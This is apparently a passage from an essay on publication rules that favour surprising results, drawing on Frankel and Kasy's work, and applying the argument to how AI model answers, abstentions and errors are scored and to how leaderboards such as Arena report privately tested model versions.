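The rule favours surprising results over statistically significant ones, so here the journal publishes the null result and rejects a significant one. Surprise depends on what people already believe: if everyone expected the programme to have no effect, an estimate of zero would change no decision and the journal would not publish it.

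Frankel and Kasy also prove that published estimates are unbiased only if the journal ignores the results when it decides what to publish. Favouring surprising results helps people making decisions now, but it makes the literature less reliable for anyone who takes it at face value. The case for favouring them is also weaker if more evidence is coming. A precise null result can then be worth publishing even if it changes no decision now, because it stops a noisy later study from misleading people. If the journal aims instead to publish estimates close to the truth, it can be better to favour unsurprising results.

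The main model leaves out researchers' incentives, a serious omission for anyone deciding whether to adopt registered reports. If journals reward surprises, researchers have a reason to manufacture them. One extension lets researchers choose how precise to make their studies, but it doesn't cover p-hacking. The model is most convincing as advice about which honest results deserve prominence. In the American Economic Association's *Publishing the most valuable findings* (2022), Frankel summed up the message to reformers as "we have to be careful here". In *Of Forking Paths and Tied Hands* (2021), Kasy considers a system in which different outlets serve different purposes. One could record every result while another drew attention to the few that should change a decision.

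The argument does apply to abstentions, but it supports penalties for errors. Someone who gets no answer does what they would have done anyway, so "I don't know" usually neither helps nor harms them. A correct answer can improve their decision, and a wrong one can make it worse. Scoring replies by their effect on the decision therefore gives correct answers a positive score, abstentions zero and wrong answers a negative score, which is how abstention scoring works. Accuracy scoring leaves out the harm done by wrong answers. Giving abstentions full marks would be just as wrong, because that treats an unhelpful reply as a useful one.

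An abstention can be worth more than zero if it changes what the person does. Someone about to take a medicine from memory may call a pharmacist first if a chatbot responds that it isn't sure of the dose. A bare "I don't know" is less likely to have that effect than a reply that explains what information is missing and who would have it.

Leaderboards can highlight the best results and still publish all of them much more easily than journals can. Arena argued that private testing helps people find the best models, which is a reasonable aim when hundreds are competing for attention. But Arena could put the winner at the top, score it on new votes and list the other 26 versions on a separate page, which would hardly inconvenience readers who only want to know which model to use.
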